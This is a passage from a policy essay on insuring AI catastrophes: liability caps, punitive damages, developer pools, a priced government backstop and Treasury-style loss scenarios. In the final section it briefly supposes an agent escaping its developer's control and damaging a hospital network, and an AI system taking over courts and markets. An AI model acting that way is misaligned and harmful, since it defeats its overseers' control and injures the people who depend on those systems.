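The claim about care is also doubtful. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year. A developer that would owe the full trillion, and could pay it, would take the precaution. With liability capped at $200 billion, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $200 million a year, so the developer would not take it. Trout is right only if developers have already taken every precaution of this sort by the time their liability reaches $200 billion, and the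 paper offers no evidence of that. Less activity is also not always a loss, since some training runs may not be worth their risk.

Weil would deal with losses too large to collect by increasing punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that nearly became catastrophes. If an accident did $100 million of damage and had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion, a court could add up to $5 billion for the risk. The developer would pay while it still had money. Other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages to make AI liability easier to insure. Weil's approach also depends on a court's estimate of how close the accident came to catastrophe, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

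The main question for the rivals is how much they can pay without also failing. A limit set as a percentage of revenue would suit such a fast-changing industry better than a fixed sum. At 5%, based on October's figures, Anthropic would owe at most about $4 billion a year and OpenAI $2.5 billion. Together they would contribute up to $46 billion over seven years if their revenue stayed level. The limit would fall if customers left, which would protect the companies but leave less money for victims. A minimum based on revenue before the disaster would share that risk more evenly between the companies and victims.

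### What a government backstop should charge for

The government is exposed to an AI catastrophe whether or not it promises to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government can't credibly refuse to rescue critical industries or help the public after a disaster, so developers already have a free, unwritten guarantee. Damage claims might be the smaller part of the cost. If output fell by $3 trillion and the government normally collected a sixth of output in tax, it would lose $500 billion of revenue, five times the direct damage in the $100 billion case.

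If the government explicitly promised to cover losses, it could at least charge for the coverage. Suppose it covers losses between $100 billion and $300 billion, and any disaster that exceeds $100 billion uses the full $200 billion of coverage.

| Chance of such a disaster each year | Expected cost to the government | Fee for each of six developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $3.3 million |
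| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $33 million |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $333 million |

A private insurer would add a large margin for uncertainty and for the capital it must hold. The government can borrow more cheaply, but it should charge some margin too, since it would be paying out just as its tax revenue fell. Even the highest fee in the table would be well under 1% of Anthropic's current revenue.

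*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme, which collects money only after an attack, a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. Collecting afterwards would be riskier with AI, because an AI disaster might ruin the few companies that owed the money, whereas an attack on a city leaves thousands of other policyholders to charge. A fee in advance is therefore more important for AI. It should rise with the danger of what a developer is building, and a developer that refuses inspection should pay the highest rate or lose its cover.

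### Asking insurers to price an imaginary disaster

Someone would have to estimate the losses in each layer without a loss history. The Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. Once a year its Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses from it, an exercise it calls a data call.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into a group of data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and an assumed length for the cloud outage, up to 168 hours. Insurers work out their property, business and disability claims, then how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the government would owe. A contractor collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the companies'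 names.

Insurers with at least $10 million of premiums in the relevant lines have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose an AI version, arguing that insurers already know how to price many of the consequences because a blackout costs much the same whatever causes it. The results would also cover much more of the market than a 2023 exercise at the insurance market Lloyd's, because more than 700 companies were expected to take part in the government programme in 2017, compared with 57 in the Lloyd's exercise.

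The most useful result for a pool might be a measure of insurers' silent cover for AI. Many insurers don't know which of their customers use a given model, and they would have to find out to answer a data call about what would happen if one popular model gave wrong answers for a week.

The exercise has gaps, though. Insurers would count only what they insure, so the total would leave out uninsured victims' losses. They estimate the cost of an attack that the Treasury assumes will happen, which helps decide how large a layer should be but not what to charge for it. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI disaster could spread across the world or set off further disasters, while a data call covers one limited event.

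The government could also send the same scenario to the developers and ask each to estimate its lost revenue, the payments it could not cancel and the cash it would have left for an assessment. If six developers reported that they could together pay $40 billion after a disaster that insurers estimated would cause $100 billion in losses, the government would know before any disaster that the pool could not pay $60 billion of what it had promised. Developers would have reason to overstate their finances to investors and understate them to the pool, so somebody would have to audit the answers.

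### Losses that no pool can pay for

No pool can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. A lesser disaster could also leave a pool unable to pay if it destroyed the institutions that make payment possible. An assessment needs a court or agency to enforce it, a bond needs a working financial market, and a backstop needs a government that can still tax and borrow. If an AI system or the people controlling it had taken over those institutions, survivors with valid claims might have nowhere to bring them.

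*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that nobody can insure against extinction, but suggests that covering smaller, related risks may help to control that risk. If a pool had to pay $2 billion because an agent escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital network, the members would have a reason to fix the weakness that let it escape, and the fix might also prevent something much worse. This works only if smaller disasters with the same causes happen before the worst ones. A pool could not bill a developer whose first serious failure caused extinction, so for that kind of risk the government would need the power to stop a training run or a release beforehand.
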